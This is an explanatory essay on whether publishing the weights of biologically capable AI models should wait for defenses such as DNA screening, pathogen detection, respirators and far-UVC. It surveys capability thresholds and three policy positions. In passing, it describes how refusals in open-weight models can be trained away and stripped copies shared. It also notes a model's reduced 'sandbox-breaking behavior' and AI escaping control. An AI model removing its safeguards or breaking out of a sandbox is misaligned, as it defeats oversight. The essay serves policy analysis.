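# Should open release of biologically capable AI models wait for biodefense?

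## Open-weight models, biological risk and what readiness means

Some AI developers publish their models for anyone to download. Some AI models may soon give substantial help to people who want to make biological weapons, or may already do so. The debate about open release and biodefense is about what would have to be true of the world before a developer should publish a model that could give such help.

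One answer is that open release need not wait for any biodefense, because the benefits of publishing are large and the added danger is small. Another is that release should wait until certain defenses are in place. Companies that make DNA to order would check what they are selling and to whom, new outbreaks would be detected early, and hospitals would hold enough respirators to keep working through one. A rule that ties publication to defenses like these is called a readiness condition. Such a rule is unusual because a developer could do everything right and still have to wait for hospitals to buy respirators.

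### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they encode what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the company, and users send it requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and open release means publishing those weights. People often call such models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this label is loose, because most developers don't release the training data or the training process. The framework was written jointly by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that releases the open-weight GLM models.

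Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional". A developer that publishes a model too early cannot correct the mistake, because taking down the download page leaves every existing copy in place. A developer that waits too long can quickly correct the mistake by publishing, though this does not recover the research and products that people would have built in the meantime. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments keep some leverage after publication, but only at particular chokepoints.

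Open release removes safeguards that depend on requests passing through systems the developer controls. Anthropic, a closed developer, uses several of these. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that automatic filters on Fable block most biology research tasks and pass the requests to an older model, Opus 5. Anthropic had also retuned the filters, which in early testing blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than on the previous version. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to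 manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", it banned the accounts and reported them.

Filters, logs and account bans operate outside the model, so they don't apply to anyone who runs a private copy. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in joint guidance for businesses that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" (quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, 2026).

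Refusals are different because a developer trains them into the weights, so users download them with the model. But users can then train the model further. Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release, and they report that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. A skilled team can remove the refusals once and upload the modified model for others to use. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model already has such a version.

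There are two partial exceptions. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data lasts better than refusals do, because nobody can reactivate what the model never learned, although a user can still feed the missing material back in. The largest models also take a lot of computing power and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues think that misuse at the frontier will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This second barrier is weaker than it looks, because once someone uploads a copy with the safeguards removed, other users only need to be able to run it.

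### Two kinds of bio-capable model

A bio-capable model here means one that can substantially help someone make or design dangerous biological agents. The usual measure of that help is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task when they use the model. Uplift depends on both the person and the model, so a model that greatly expands what a beginner can do may save a virologist only an hour.

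General language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, take questions in ordinary language and return explanations, plans and troubleshooting advice. The main worry is that they help novices with known biological agents. Sceptics used to reply that novices could find the same information with a web search. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, disagrees. He says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting everything put together in one answer is starkly different from hunting for the pieces yourself and probably failing.

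Biological design models work on sequences and structures instead of prose. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein. Evo 2, which its developers trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs of DNA, can generate new genome-scale sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews work in which researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and got 16 viable ones in the laboratory. It also notes that nobody has yet published an experimentally validated, AI-designed novel human pathogen. The worry is that experts could use these tools to create new agents, because only experts can use them at all. A Transformer reporter with a PhD in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database, and their eyes glazed over at the results.

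The dispute over waiting is mainly about general language models, because many design models are already open. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the tools that the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. A readiness condition would come too late for those tools, though it could still apply to better design models released later. General models also have more potential users than design models and could help an untrained person more.

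General models and specialist biological tools are becoming harder to separate, though. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put their biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialist tools and explain the output in plain language. Some evidence suggests that general models can also rebuild the tools. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers asked OpenAI's newest closed model to reproduce published biological AI tools from the scientific papers describing them, and in some cases it exceeded the published performance. The same model answered about 61% of the questions on a test of virology laboratory troubleshooting, where the expert baseline is about 22%. As Chan and colleagues say of this benchmark, answering test questions well is not the same as completing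 an experiment. But if general models can operate the specialist tools, then publishing a general model also lets more people use biological design models that have been public for years.

### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

The large closed developers handle this with capability thresholds, which Anthropic describes as if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a threshold, for example by being able to assist biological weapons work, the company applies stricter safeguards.

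OpenAI rates a model "High" in biological and chemical capability if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The first product it put in this class was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the user's behalf, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI did so on July 17, 2025, the date of its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the model's abilities and test results. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice this kind of help, and it described the decision as precautionary. It then made the same decision for the reasoning model in GPT-5.

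Anthropic uses two levels, and Anthropic gave their full wording in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model reaches it by being able to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
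- CB-2 covers novel weapons. The people helped are, for example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and the potential damage lies far beyond that of COVID-19.

Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, and by September was describing it as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons.

It is hard to say when a Claude model first reached CB-1. Anthropic switched on an earlier set of protections, called ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the Mythos Preview card was the first under the new version. Anthropic wrote in that card that it was hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1, but applied the safeguards anyway. In June, Anthropic said it was treating Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it stated outright that Mythos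 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon.

By Anthropic's account, no Claude model has reached CB-2, but the margin is shrinking. The company called its June decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have changed its decision.

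So "treated as reaching the threshold" often means that a company could not rule out that its model reaches it, which is a much weaker finding than that a novice can build a weapon with the model. Uplift also depends on the baseline, which in Anthropic's Mythos Preview tests was the tools available in 2023. The argument over open release is usually about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. A model can provide large uplift over 2023 tools and still add almost no risk if an equally capable one is already free to download.

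The larger difficulty for open release is that a developer may find the "if" of an if-then commitment satisfied and have no way to carry out the "then". The safeguards that CB-1 triggers are real-time filters and controls on who may bypass them, and publishing a model's weights removes both. OpenAI dealt with this in August 2025 by checking that its open-weight model, gpt-oss, was below the risk threshold. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, and that it still did worse than a closed model that was itself below "High". This approach works only while the models tested stay below the threshold.

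Tse and colleagues move toward a readiness condition by setting the risk threshold according to both the exposure a release creates and a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. The same model can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on how resilient that society is at the time. They name mandatory checks on DNA orders as one source of resilience. This is a striking position for an open-weight developer, Z.AI, to endorse, though they stop short of a rule that release must wait. When Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 and gave vetted security partners access first, it was waiting for its own safety evaluations and release preparations. A readiness condition would require it to wait until society could withstand and recover from the harm a release might cause.

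### The defenses and what counts as ready

Four defenses come up again and again in this debate.

- Synthesis screening means that makers of DNA and RNA check what each customer orders and who the customer is.
- Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so that a laboratory can find a pathogen without looking for it by name.
- Stockpiled protective equipment, above all respirators, keeps people from breathing in a pathogen during an outbreak.
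- Far-UVC is ultraviolet light of about 200 to 235 nanometres, which inactivates airborne pathogens in rooms while people are using them.

Screening, sequencing, respirators and far-UVC do three different jobs. Screening denies access to materials at the step where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, which Chan and colleagues identify as the critical control point. Sequencing detects an outbreak, which protects nobody by itself but determines how early everyone else can start responding. Respirators and far-UVC block transmission, and they are the only two of the four that still help once a pathogen is known to be spreading. They do much less against an agent that does not travel through the air. No single measure covers every route, which is why Steph Guerra sets out a layered strategy in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026).

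A broad-spectrum defense works against many pathogens, including unknown ones. Far-UVC and metagenomic sequencing qualify, as do respirators, which filter particles whatever they contain. A vaccine against one virus does not qualify, and screening is only partly broad because it has often relied on comparing orders with sequences already known to be hazardous. The difference matters when comparing the two kinds of model. A good screening list and an existing vaccine help a lot against a novice with a known agent, but they may help little against an expert team with a new one. Defense against that team would then depend mainly on broad-spectrum measures.

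Biodefense readiness is the degree to which these defenses are deployed and working. Inventing or funding a defense does not count toward it. For example, a respirator design that performs well in a laboratory is only an invention. A stockpile of a million respirators is better, but it is ready only when the people who keep hospitals and power stations running can be wearing them within days. The same distinction applies to news reports. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a November 2026 digest from Homeland Security Newswire, lists a company that says its model can identify engineered pathogens offline, and new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA that drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Neither the company's claim nor the new policy yet shows how many dangerous orders or outbreaks would be missed.

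### Three positions

The public argument has so far been about open weights in general. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that open models "broaden defensive capability", though they meant defense against hackers. Within days, CBS News reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. There are three positions on the narrower question of bio-capable models and biodefense.

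Some people would keep the weights of a biologically capable model closed until the defenses that could contain its misuse are deployed and working. Others want a limited delay. They would build as much defense as possible between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its becoming widely available, a period the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the adaptation buffer, but would not make release depend on completing those defenses. A third group would not delay open release for biodefense at all, because they think the added risk is too small or the benefits too large to justify waiting, or because they expect someone else to publish an equivalent model anyway.

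## The case for waiting until defenses are in place

An early, clear version of the case for waiting appeared in December 2023, in an exchange on the online forum LessWrong. The exchange began with *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (Kaufman, 2023), a post by Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pathogens that spread unnoticed. He granted that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the American anthrax letters of 2001, killed only five people. But he expected worse attacks in future, because starting a pandemic requires less knowledge, talent and money than it used to. His example was someone asking for help from an open-source model a few generations ahead of those of 2023, with its refusals removed.

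A commenter objected that Kaufman had assumed the terrorist would have a powerful model while everyone else had only 2023 technology. Once the weights are public, DNA companies and the police can run the model too, and a DNA company could use it to spot a suspicious order. The commenter expected defenders to come out ahead in the long run, but admitted that in the short run people can devise new attacks faster than others can harden defenses. The commenter therefore suggested following a practice from computer security, in which defenders get early access and time to fix weaknesses before the model is released to everyone.

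Kaufman replied that he didn't disagree, but that a lot needed fixing first. He wanted companies that do biological work for hire to check who their customers are, and he wanted good synthesis screening, limits on access to biological design tools, metagenomic surveillance and "much better PPE" (protective equipment). He didn't think publishing the model would make people appreciably less safe once those defenses were in place, but he said getting there would take "much more than 90d".

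### Biology has no vendor

The ninety days are a convention among computer security researchers. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it and waits about that long before publishing the details. Kaufman (2023), in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture*, an essay written a few months before the exchange, thinks this openness has greatly benefited computing. It works because the company can repair the program, other programmers can avoid the same mistake, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves. Biology, he writes, has no equivalent of the software company. A fix for one specific danger can take years, a fully general one may be impossible, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive.

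Kaufman asks readers to imagine that computer security had never developed as a field because the few people who found flaws kept them to themselves. In that world, cars drive themselves and robots perform surgery, but their software is no more secure than early email software, and the original programmers have moved on. If researchers suddenly began to publish their attacks, many people would get hurt before anyone could rebuild the software. Kaufman thinks biology's defenses are in roughly this condition.

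A publication deadline also puts pressure on the software company, which will look negligent if it has done nothing by then. Announcing a biologically capable model ninety days ahead would put no comparable pressure on anyone, since no single company is responsible for a country's respirators or DNA suppliers. A fixed date therefore gives no assurance that the defenses will be ready, which is the reason for tying release to their actual state instead.

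The analogy is limited, though, because Kaufman's essay is about whether to publish knowledge of vulnerabilities, which is useful mainly for attacking or repairing the things they affect. A general language model has millions of harmless uses, so withholding one gives up much more benefit than keeping quiet about a flaw. Kaufman's list would also be hard to apply as a rule, because it ends in "etc." and he didn't specify how good the screening or how much better the equipment would have to be.

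### How the idea entered release policy

In September 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues put a similar view to developers and governments in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They recommended recognizing that some highly capable models will be too risky to open "at least initially". These may include models that can materially help develop biological weapons. The same models may become safe to open later, as society grows more resilient and safety mechanisms improve. The researchers said they were not claiming that existing models were already too dangerous, and they made no prediction about the next generation.

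Seger and colleagues take from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe a set of factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more:

- whether attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can absorb and apply it
- how many extra people will work on solutions once it is public
- whether effective solutions exist
- how hard it is to spread those solutions to everyone who needs them.

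Ordinary software does well on the last two factors, because a patch usually removes the flaw and reaches users through an automatic update. Pandemic defenses do badly on both. Even a perfect respirator has to reach each person who needs one. Seger and colleagues tentatively conclude that openness will probably favor attackers more as AI models grow more capable. They were mostly considering flaws in the models themselves, so applying their factors to pathogens extends their argument.

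A later post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, makes the link to biodefense more directly. It argues that releasing models able to help with bioweapons would cause a high number of expected deaths because the necessary biodefense measures are missing. Better synthesis screening would reduce the risk, and much more advanced biodefense technology would eliminate it. The post puts the expected damage at 100 billion dollars a year or more, and concludes that release at that level of capability would be harmful on balance unless it also helps with larger problems that come up later. Someone who thinks open weights prevent a worse problem, such as a few companies controlling all advanced AI, could therefore accept the estimate and still publish the weights.

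In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should defer opening a model until there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. They say that societal resilience, including tighter biosecurity, has to advance in parallel with open models. They also accept that some future models may never qualify for open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

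At least one open-weight developer has accepted part of the case for waiting. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) bases the release decision on whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem around it is ready. The company writes that a model it holds back today "can become less risky as the ecosystem changes". But when it released its Inkling models, it relied mainly on a finding that they added little to the risk from open models already available. It has not yet said how it would measure readiness, and the defenses it describes are mostly against hacking.

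### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The fullest current version of the case for waiting is the framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI. It sets out four dimensions that a developer should assess before publishing.

- The deployment environment is the setting in which people run the model, including the local law and any oversight. Publishing weights exposes the model to every such setting at once, so the developer should treat a given capability as dangerous sooner than a closed developer would.
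- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Human users range from ordinary people with off-the-shelf jailbreaks, through skilled developers and professional teams, to groups with resources comparable to those of an AI company. A release reaches all of them at once.
- The enabling capability is what the model makes possible. The developer should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it by training it further, even if the released version refuses to help.
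- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

The exposure a release creates depends on the model's capability, the threat sources and the environment. A model crosses the threshold when that exposure exceeds what a society can absorb. Suppose a model can coach a biology graduate through making a known virus. Releasing the model might be unacceptable while suppliers ship DNA without checks and hospitals have no spare respirators, but it might be acceptable five years later if both problems had been solved.

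The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that others have modified for malicious purposes. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving vetted researchers access or by hosting the model itself while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, where a model exceeds a threshold set for a domain such as biological threats, the developer suspends or postpones release until it has evaluated the model again. A readiness condition could apply at that second evaluation, since better defenses might move the model out of the red zone.

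Tse and colleagues ask assessors to make a holistic judgment across the four dimensions. They set no numerical test of resilience, such as a stockpile size, a detection time or the share of DNA suppliers that would have to screen.

Their definition also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a published model is available to every society. Even if one country screens all its DNA orders, an attacker can order from a country that screens none, and a contagious virus can spread between them. For pandemic agents, the relevant resilience may therefore be closer to that of the least prepared country than to that of the developer's country.

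Resilience can also fall, as respirators expire and governments cut surveillance budgets once an outbreak fades from memory. Tse and colleagues say the response has to shift to the surrounding ecosystem if a released model ends up in the red zone. A readiness condition would therefore have to require defenses that will last, not just work on the day of release.

### Testing the argument

None of these authors sets the argument out in full, but it needs roughly six premises:

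1. A bio-capable model without its safeguards gives substantial help to people who want to cause mass casualties.
2. Publishing its weights gives that help to people who would not otherwise have had it.
3. Attackers can make use of the model before defenders can protect the public against it.
4. Defenses can be good enough to make the added danger small.
5. Publishing too early is a much worse mistake than publishing too late.
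6. The weights, and equivalent ones from other developers, can stay closed until the defenses work.

If all six premises hold, developers should keep the weights closed until the defenses work. Someone who rejects any one premise can reject the conclusion.

Whether AI models give substantial help is still in dispute. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 5.2% of novices with AI models from 2025 completed a set of virus laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Current models are considerably stronger, so the result is weak evidence about whether they help. The Belfer Center at Harvard says the remaining barriers include access to laboratories, trained staff and specialized equipment, and the need for experimental validation. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that much laboratory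 skill is tacit and biological data are noisy, so better measurements may not settle the question soon.

Even a modest probability that a model would substantially help someone cause a pandemic could justify delaying its release until defenses are in place. But the lower that probability is, the more the benefits of release count, so the weakness of the evidence still limits how long a wait is reasonable.

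Whether publishing a model gives anyone new access depends on what is already available. Özcan and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which Anthropic put extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published an updated version of its open-weight model R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The case shows how one company's caution can achieve little if another publishes a comparable model, though it doesn't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, because general benchmarks don't measure help with weapons.

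A developer can always say that its model adds only slightly to the risk already posed by the last open model. If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow a great deal without any one release looking unacceptable. Tse and colleagues recognize this and want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk has changed the threshold. This supports waiting, but only for capabilities that are not yet public.

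In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei made the most prominent recent claim that attackers could act before defenses are ready. He worried that capable models could let attackers quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while defending against those viruses would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines. He presented this as a worry that testing should examine.

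Amodei asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, rather than a readiness condition, and he opposes a ban on open weights. He thinks testing should determine whether open models carry more risk, and that it would have to be global, including China, to be effective. Testing a model can show what an attacker could do with it but not whether hospitals have enough respirators, so a developer could pass or fail Amodei's tests without learning anything about defenses, the other half of the comparison that Tse and colleagues want.

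The LessWrong commenter's objection still needs an answer, because defenders do benefit from capable models. One option is to give them access without publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a plan to provide trusted public-interest institutions with advanced capabilities before a biological crisis occurs. This would cover a national health agency but might not cover a small DNA supplier in a country where OpenAI has no partners, and an attacker may choose that supplier for this reason. Tse and colleagues say that open release can increase resilience by letting defenders adapt models locally and respond faster. Withholding weights could therefore delay some of the defenses that are supposed to be in place before release. The problem is most serious for screening and detection, since respirators and air disinfection depend much less on who can download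 a model.

**Adequate defenses.** Kaufman thinks a general fix may not be possible, which casts some doubt on this premise. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that eliminating the risk through biodefense might require far more capable AI systems. If so, requiring zero added risk would amount to an indefinite ban on publishing bio-capable models. Kaufman asked only for defenses good enough that the model would no longer make an appreciable difference, which a society might be able to achieve.

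**The downside of acting early.** The case for waiting rests partly on the fact that open release is irreversible and delay is not. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander nevertheless argues against acting in advance. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly once a small one occurs. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that the first AI-assisted anthrax attack to kill two people would lead to a ban on open weights.

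Alexander's argument relies on a small attack coming first. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempt during the interval, though he thinks attacks would more likely become both more frequent and deadlier. The people who worry Kaufman most want human extinction, and he also expects them to have little interest in killing a few people. A ban after the first attack would leave every downloaded copy in circulation. Alexander's argument works better for anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person, than for a virus that does.

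**The wait must last until defenses are ready.** A developer can control its own release but not its competitors', and open models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones. If an equivalent model becomes public after a year, a defense that takes five years will arrive too late. This practical objection holds even if the other five premises are true.

### Whether one defense is enough

The length of the wait also depends on how the defenses work together. A developer can release the model as soon as the first good defense works if the defenses are substitutes, meaning that one can do the job of another. But if they are complements, meaning that each needs the others to be useful, the developer has to wait until the slowest one is ready.

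Suppose that four defenses each have a 70% chance of working by a certain date, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one works by then is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%, while the probability that all four do is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice the same governments would fund several of the defenses, so the chances would not be independent and the gap would be smaller.

Real defenses are a mixture of the two. Screening can stop an attack by itself if it keeps the attacker from getting the DNA. Detection and respirators depend on each other, because an early warning is of little use to a hospital with no equipment, and stored equipment protects nobody until someone decides to hand it out. Let *s* be the chance that screening stops an attack, *d* the chance that an outbreak which gets past screening is detected in time, and *r* the chance that protective equipment then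 contains it. The chance that the attack succeeds is

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d* × *r*).

If, to use invented numbers, screening works 80% of the time and detection and equipment each work 50% of the time, the attack succeeds 15% of the time. Perfect screening would reduce this to zero, but perfect equipment would reduce it only to 10%, because half of the outbreaks would still be detected too late.

But CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* points out that a fixed screening list will miss the first dangerous organism that isn't on it, though it considers designing such an organism well beyond current AI systems. If screening has no chance of catching the order, the attack in this example succeeds 75% of the time. Screening might therefore be nearly enough to justify publishing a model that helps novices with known viruses, while a model that helps experts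 design new ones would have to wait for detection and protection as well. Far-UVC lamps could make up for some weakness in detection, though, because lamps that are already running don't need a warning.

Kaufman mostly treats the defenses on his list as a package. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* gives partial credit for each improvement, and experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists favored layers of defense across both AI and biology. Layers can mean either that one catches what another misses or that every layer has to work. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment, which allows both readings, so two careful assessors could agree that a country has excellent screening and empty stockpiles but disagree about whether the same model belongs in the green zone or the red one.

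## The case for a limited delay used to build defenses

The case for waiting depends on every capable developer keeping its weights closed until the defenses work. Helen Toner doubts that anyone can arrange this. In her April 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, and that society should use the time before then to prepare.

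### Why restricting access gets harder

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping AI that could assist catastrophic attacks away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and putting safeguards in the models. She agrees that AI may make it much easier to release a novel bioweapon or hack critical infrastructure, that some people will try, and that society has no reliable way of stopping them. But she doesn't think this makes strict, indefinite control over access the only answer.

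Her objection is that matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, even though training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. In 2020, the computing power needed to train it cost an estimated 4.6 million dollars or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate, a capability that first cost 100 million dollars would cost 10 million after two years and 1 million after four. One pair of models is weak evidence for a rate, but Bernardi and colleagues expect the decline to continue because algorithms and hardware are both becoming more efficient.

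Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target covers the most advanced current systems, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to know how fast companies are approaching human-level AI can watch the few that own enormous computing clusters. A policy with a fixed-capability target addresses one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. At first only a few companies can build a model with that ability, but the number grows every year, and the government has to watch all of them.

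Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which each advance in nuclear technology reduces the uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective. She writes that an AI task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

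Some supporters of open models conclude from this that governments should not restrict access. Toner thinks this does nothing about the underlying problem, since the attacks would still be possible.

### The adaptation buffer

Her alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can build defenses against it. For biology she suggests:

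- monitoring and screening access to key materials and services, including DNA synthesis
- investing in broad medical countermeasures, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in the capacity to scale up vaccines and treatments quickly
- stockpiling protective equipment for rapid distribution
- expanding disease detection.

Toner says she isn't a biosecurity expert and that these are "not actually the right recommendations", only a sketch of how much effort is needed. Most of them don't need AI. She expects frontier models to help with some defenses, but doesn't think having the newest model is enough to protect against attackers with an older one.

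There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can hold back openly available equivalents for a while, which Toner supports as "precautionary friction". Researchers can also forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by running uplift trials, so that preparation begins sooner. The time available is then

*f* + *g* + *h*,

where *f* is the warning before a frontier model has the capability, *g* is the usual gap before an open model matches it, and *h* is any extra delay that developers agree to. With invented values of six, nine and three months, the buffer lasts 18 months. A government could buy respirators in that time, but a vaccine program that takes five years would finish three and a half years late. To cover it by delay alone, developers would have to hold back for 45 months instead of three, and every developer with an equivalent model would have to take part.

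In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. OpenAI had just written that its models were on the cusp of being able to do this. By her account, the time since then has already used up part of the buffer.

She also acknowledges that the strategy could fail because the buffer is too short or the defenses are too hard to build. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous, leaving almost no buffer. She writes that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

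### Where defenses can intervene

Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide which defenses to build. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Withholding weights limits diffusion, while adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage.

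The paper's examples are about elections, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also works for biology. Suppose someone uses an open-weight model to try to make a respiratory virus and release it in an airport.

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive. A DNA supplier might check the order and refuse it, or the fear of prosecution might put the person off.
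- Defense reduces the initial harm once the attempt is under way. If the person does make the virus and release it, far-UVC lamps in the terminal could reduce the number of travelers who catch it.
- Remedy limits what happens after the first infections. A hospital could find the virus through metagenomic sequencing, and health workers could put on stockpiled respirators while companies develop a vaccine.

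In this example, most of Toner's proposals (detection, stockpiles and faster vaccine production) would help only after people had fallen ill. Screening would act before the pathogen was released, and a universal vaccine could protect travelers that day if they had already taken it. Her list doesn't include cleaner air.

Society also has to build the defenses. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to complete a cycle of identifying a risk, assessing possible responses, putting some into practice and measuring whether they work. They recommend staged release because the delay gives society more time to complete this cycle. But they warn that knowing about a danger is often not enough. Countries took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its harms were widely understood, partly because such measures need capable institutions and, in many cases, international cooperation.

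### When the time runs out first

A readiness condition ends the delay when the defenses work, while Toner's adaptation buffer ends when the capability becomes widely available, even if hospitals still have no respirators. The difference matters most if governments waste the time, because only a readiness condition would then keep the developer waiting.

A delay on its own may achieve little, because a government may cut its defenses even during a much-publicized warning. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which argues for resilience over restriction, notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main American civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027 while Anthropic's Mythos model was causing alarm about AI-driven hacking.

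Toner's argument about falling costs explains why somebody will eventually match the first developer's model. Supporters of a readiness condition can also reply that this isn't a reason for the first developer to publish today, when doing so might bring the danger forward by a year or more.

Toner's side replies that waiting protects people only while equivalent models are unavailable, and that after that the developer withholds something useful for little gain. It also replies that a government trying to keep every equivalent model closed until its defenses were finished would face the uranium problem, because it would have to police more and more companies and eventually perhaps individuals. Stimson adds that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and draw money and attention away from defenses. It accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos,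 as the first model of its kind, but rejects restriction as a permanent policy.

The two positions are closer when a single developer is deciding whether to release its own weights. It could withhold them until the defenses are ready or someone else publishes an equivalent model, whichever comes first. The developer would then wait for defenses only as long as waiting makes a difference, and would accept Toner's point about what happens afterwards. But the least cautious capable developer would in practice set the date for everyone. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when she presses them, that they want open releases delayed by a year or two, which she says "isn't so different" from her own view.

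### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to create a buffer comes from computer security. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, but withheld it from the public. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, so it gave defenders what it called a head start.

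Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations got access. The general public waited about nine weeks, until Anthropic released the safeguarded version, Fable 5, on June 9.

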